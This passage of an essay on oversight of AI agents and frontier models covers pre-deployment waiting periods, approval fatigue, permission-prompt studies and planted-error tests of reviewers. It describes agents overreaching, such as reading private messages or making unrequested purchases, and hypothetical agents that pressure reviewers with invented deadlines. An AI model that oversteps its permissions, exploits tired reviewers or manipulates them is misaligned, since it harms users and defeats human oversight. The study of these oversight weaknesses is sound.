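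The proposal by annawang is stricter because it would bar all internal use except safety testing during a waiting period. That period might start at ten days and rise to 90. It would begin when the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, so the company couldn't change the starting date or swap in a different version. Fewer employees would be in contact with the model during the wait, but the safety testers still would be. Their verdict matters most, so the case for pairs and limited contact is strongest for them.

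Anthropic's wait is also voluntary, so the company can waive it, though a single researcher presumably can't. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could independently check a decision to end the wait early, as long as they did not get their facts from the model or from staff who had relied on it.

The 14-day wait appears to slow AI progress only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if a company kept up the wait while AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later in the median case, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and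 a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

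The critics think the delay is too small. Häggström calculates that even six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add only 84 days, and wants AI companies to stop instead. Lifland considers the wait a step in the right direction but too short. The same estimates are encouraging for a company deciding whether it can accept the delay of examining a model before relying on it. However, a 14-day wait achieves little unless the testers use it well.

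### Too many approvals

A company finishes a new frontier model only occasionally, but an agent may ask for permission all day. If three reviewers each spent 20 minutes on each of 100 daily requests, the reviews would take 100 hours of staff time a day. Reviewing only the five most consequential requests would take five hours.

People stop reading requests when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, because reviewing its actions can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could not have made an informed decision even with plenty of time.

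*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Perhaps they have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise reversible changes, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only backup.

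*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An engineer's last 200 approvals are therefore a poor reason for a company to give the agent permanent permission for similar actions. The study suggests having prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would at least help a busy engineer decide where to focus.

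People can approve too much even when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching ones. The session took about 11 minutes, including questionnaires, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. The prompts also described each action without recommending it.

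Some of the seven unrequested actions were more objectionable than others. Nearly nine in ten of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that action, the share of actions they let through drops to 32%, though still with nobody urging them to allow any.

Yan also tested standing rules as a way to reduce the number of prompts. Participants in this group set the assistant's rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They later approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had decided on every action.

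The 66.8% partly reflects who was asked, since people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt for that kind of action. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already taken care of the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants felt highly in control under every arrangement, so asking engineers whether they feel in control is unlikely to reveal a weak arrangement.

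For a payment system, the experiment supports firm rules over rules that require the agent to ask first. If the agent has to ask, someone may have to decide while it is pressing for an answer. A company could instead rule that an agent may never change its own permissions, and that anyone who wants an exception must raise it with someone outside the project.

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how sending every agent action to a reviewer could make a company less safe. Turan used 125 possible actions and an imaginary reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and less reliable with each one after that. When the system sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent them all. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence of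 how quickly real people tire. But it shows that a company that measures safety by the number of approvals could be counting something that makes it less safe.

The reviewer model shows a similar problem. If tiredness raises each reviewer's chance of being persuaded from 30% to 70%, three independent reviewers will all approve 34% of the time. A single fresh reviewer would do slightly better, approving 30% of the time, and would take a third of the staff time.

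The burden may grow as agents work with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as one possible failure oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. A company can't hire reviewers as fast as it can copy agents, so it has to limit how many consequential actions its agents may propose in a day, or let them act freely only where people can reverse the results.

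### Measuring what the models assume

A company can estimate how often its own reviewers miss problems instead of inventing a number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. If reviewers miss 30% of the planted errors, the company can roughly estimate that a harmful request would get past a single reviewer 30% of the time.

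Planted errors can also show whether reviewers are independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of the errors. If they judge independently, all three should miss the same error about 2.7% of the time. If all three miss the same one 8% of the time, they are probably relying on something in common, and the company should find out what before hiring a fourth. Some errors are harder for everybody, which produces the same pattern, so the company should compare errors of similar difficulty. It would need to plant a few hundred errors, because three independent reviewers would all miss fewer than three in every 100 on average.

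The miss rate for planted errors probably understates how many errors a persuasive agent could get past reviewers, because no one defends the planted errors. The company could add an experiment in which an agent invents a deadline or discourages a reviewer from consulting anyone, which researchers have yet to test.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and using breaks and rotation when attention fades. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff. Reviewers who know someone is timing them may simply leave requests open for longer. A company would learn more from missed errors if it responded with a rest or a change of duties rather than a reprimand.

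They also recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. The engineer with the broken payment system does benefit, since approval may be the quickest way to end a very bad day. That is a reason to have someone else decide on the permissions, however careful the engineer is.
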